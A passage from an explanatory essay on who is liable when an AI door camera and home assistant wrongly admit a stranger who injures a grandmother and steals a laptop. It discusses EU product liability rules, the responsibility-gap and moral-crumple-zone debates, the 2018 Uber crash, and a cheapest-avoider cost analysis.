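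The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but it doesn't clearly cover a laptop that a thief carries away undamaged. It also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a family that builds its own assistant from such software may have no maker to claim against. A company that puts the same software into a product it sells is liable for it.

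A maker can also try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may limit this defence. The maker generally can't argue that the defect arose after sale if its own software update caused it.

### Is anyone responsible for a machine that learns?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the usual reasons for holding people responsible. Someone can fairly be blamed for what a machine does only if they could predict its behavior and had enough control over it. A learning machine changes with experience after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do, and neither is responsible in the traditional sense. Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic,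 or accept a gap in responsibility.

A door camera could fit his description. Suppose it learns from approvals, and the mother once let the stranger in by mistake. The software might then store the stranger's face as another picture of Maria. No programmer chose that result, and the mother didn't know that her approval would train the software.

But responsibility requires less foresight than the argument assumes. A manufacturer can't predict which stranger the camera will mistake for Maria, but it can measure how often such mistakes happen. It can also decide whether the camera should learn from a single tap. Many assistants don't change their weights during use, so their makers can test the same network that customers will have. Similarly, a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without having known whom the dog would bite, because the owner knew that dogs sometimes bite.

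Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the responsibilities people agree to give designers, companies and users, so the technology doesn't make one inevitable. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act supports her view, because Parliament decided who would answer for a self-driving car before such cars were common.

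But compensation doesn't settle every question about responsibility. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people want to punish someone for serious harm, and that a robot may cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment. An insurer's cheque would pay for the grandmother's treatment, but it wouldn't satisfy the desire to punish. It also wouldn't fix the camera, unless the insurer demanded a repair or the law required the company to make one.

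### The person nearest the machine

Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite failure, in which the wrong person is blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A person who had little control becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Air France crash of 2009, in which attention focused more on the operators' and pilots' errors than on the systems that had made those errors likely.

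A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 supports her idea but also shows its limits. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

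The driver had a job to do and wasn't doing it, so calling her a moral crumple zone doesn't make her blameless. The term explains why convicting her left the more important problem unsolved, since another bored driver in the same car might have looked away too. To judge how much blame a person deserves, we need to know what they could see, how much time they had and whether an attentive person would have stopped the harm.

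Matthias's and Elish's worries can also reinforce each other. If nobody can say who is responsible for a machine's decision, it is easy to hold the person who is on record as approving it responsible.

### Who answers for the open door?

The stranger is responsible for pushing the grandmother and taking the laptop. If the police don't find him, or he can't pay, the family will seek compensation from the maker, the mother or an insurer.

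The maker's records will contain a line showing that the mother approved the request. That proves she tapped the button, but not that she had a fair chance to notice the mistake. The result depends on what was on her screen:

| What the mother saw | What went wrong | Who probably answers, apart from the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Maria" and no picture | The camera made a mistake that she couldn't detect | The maker |
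| The name "Maria" and a clear picture of the stranger | The camera made a mistake and she didn't notice | The maker, possibly with the mother |
| "Unknown visitor" and a clear picture | She let in someone she didn't know | The mother |
| The name "Maria", because someone had held up a photograph of her | The camera accepted a picture as a person | The maker, if it should have prevented this |

The second row is the hardest to decide. The maker could argue that it provided a picture so that someone would check it. The family could answer that makers know people approve requests without looking, so a careless tap is a foreseeable use of the product, and a safe design would account for it. The family's argument seems stronger, especially if the message showed Maria's name in large letters and the picture as a thumbnail.

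How much the maker owes also depends on who makes the claim. Under the new directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the maker's liability. The mother is a third party to the grandmother's claim, so the grandmother could claim the full amount from the maker if the product was defective. The maker might then try to recover some of it from the mother under national law. If the mother had been the one with the broken wrist, a court could have reduced her compensation because her tap was careless.

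The camera, lock and assistant may come from three companies that blame one another. If more than one is liable under the directive, the grandmother can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. If a company's remote operator had opened the door, the company would normally be liable for its employee's negligence.

The case for putting most of the liability on the maker holds even if the mother is partly to blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should look for whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Suppose the assistant asks about four visitors a day, or 1,460 a year, and names the wrong person in one request in 1,000. If the mother catches 13.6 per cent of the mistakes, as the professional testers did, about 1.26 strangers get in each year. Doubling her catch rate would reduce that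 to 1.06, while halving the camera's error rate would reduce it to 0.63. The maker can also improve every customer's camera with one update, whereas each family would have to learn to pay attention separately.

If the maker had to pay for every loss, it might raise prices, stop offering remote unlocking, or demand so many confirmations that residents would tap through them faster. Residents would also have less reason to look at the picture. They can reasonably bear some of the loss when they ignore a clear warning, as in the third row, but not when the message gave them nothing to check.

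Insurance could pay the family sooner, but home insurers don't have the role that the UK gives car insurers. Some policies limit cover for theft without forced entry, and here the assistant unlocked the door. The mother should check her policy before she turns on remote unlocking, because the new directive may not cover the stolen laptop either.
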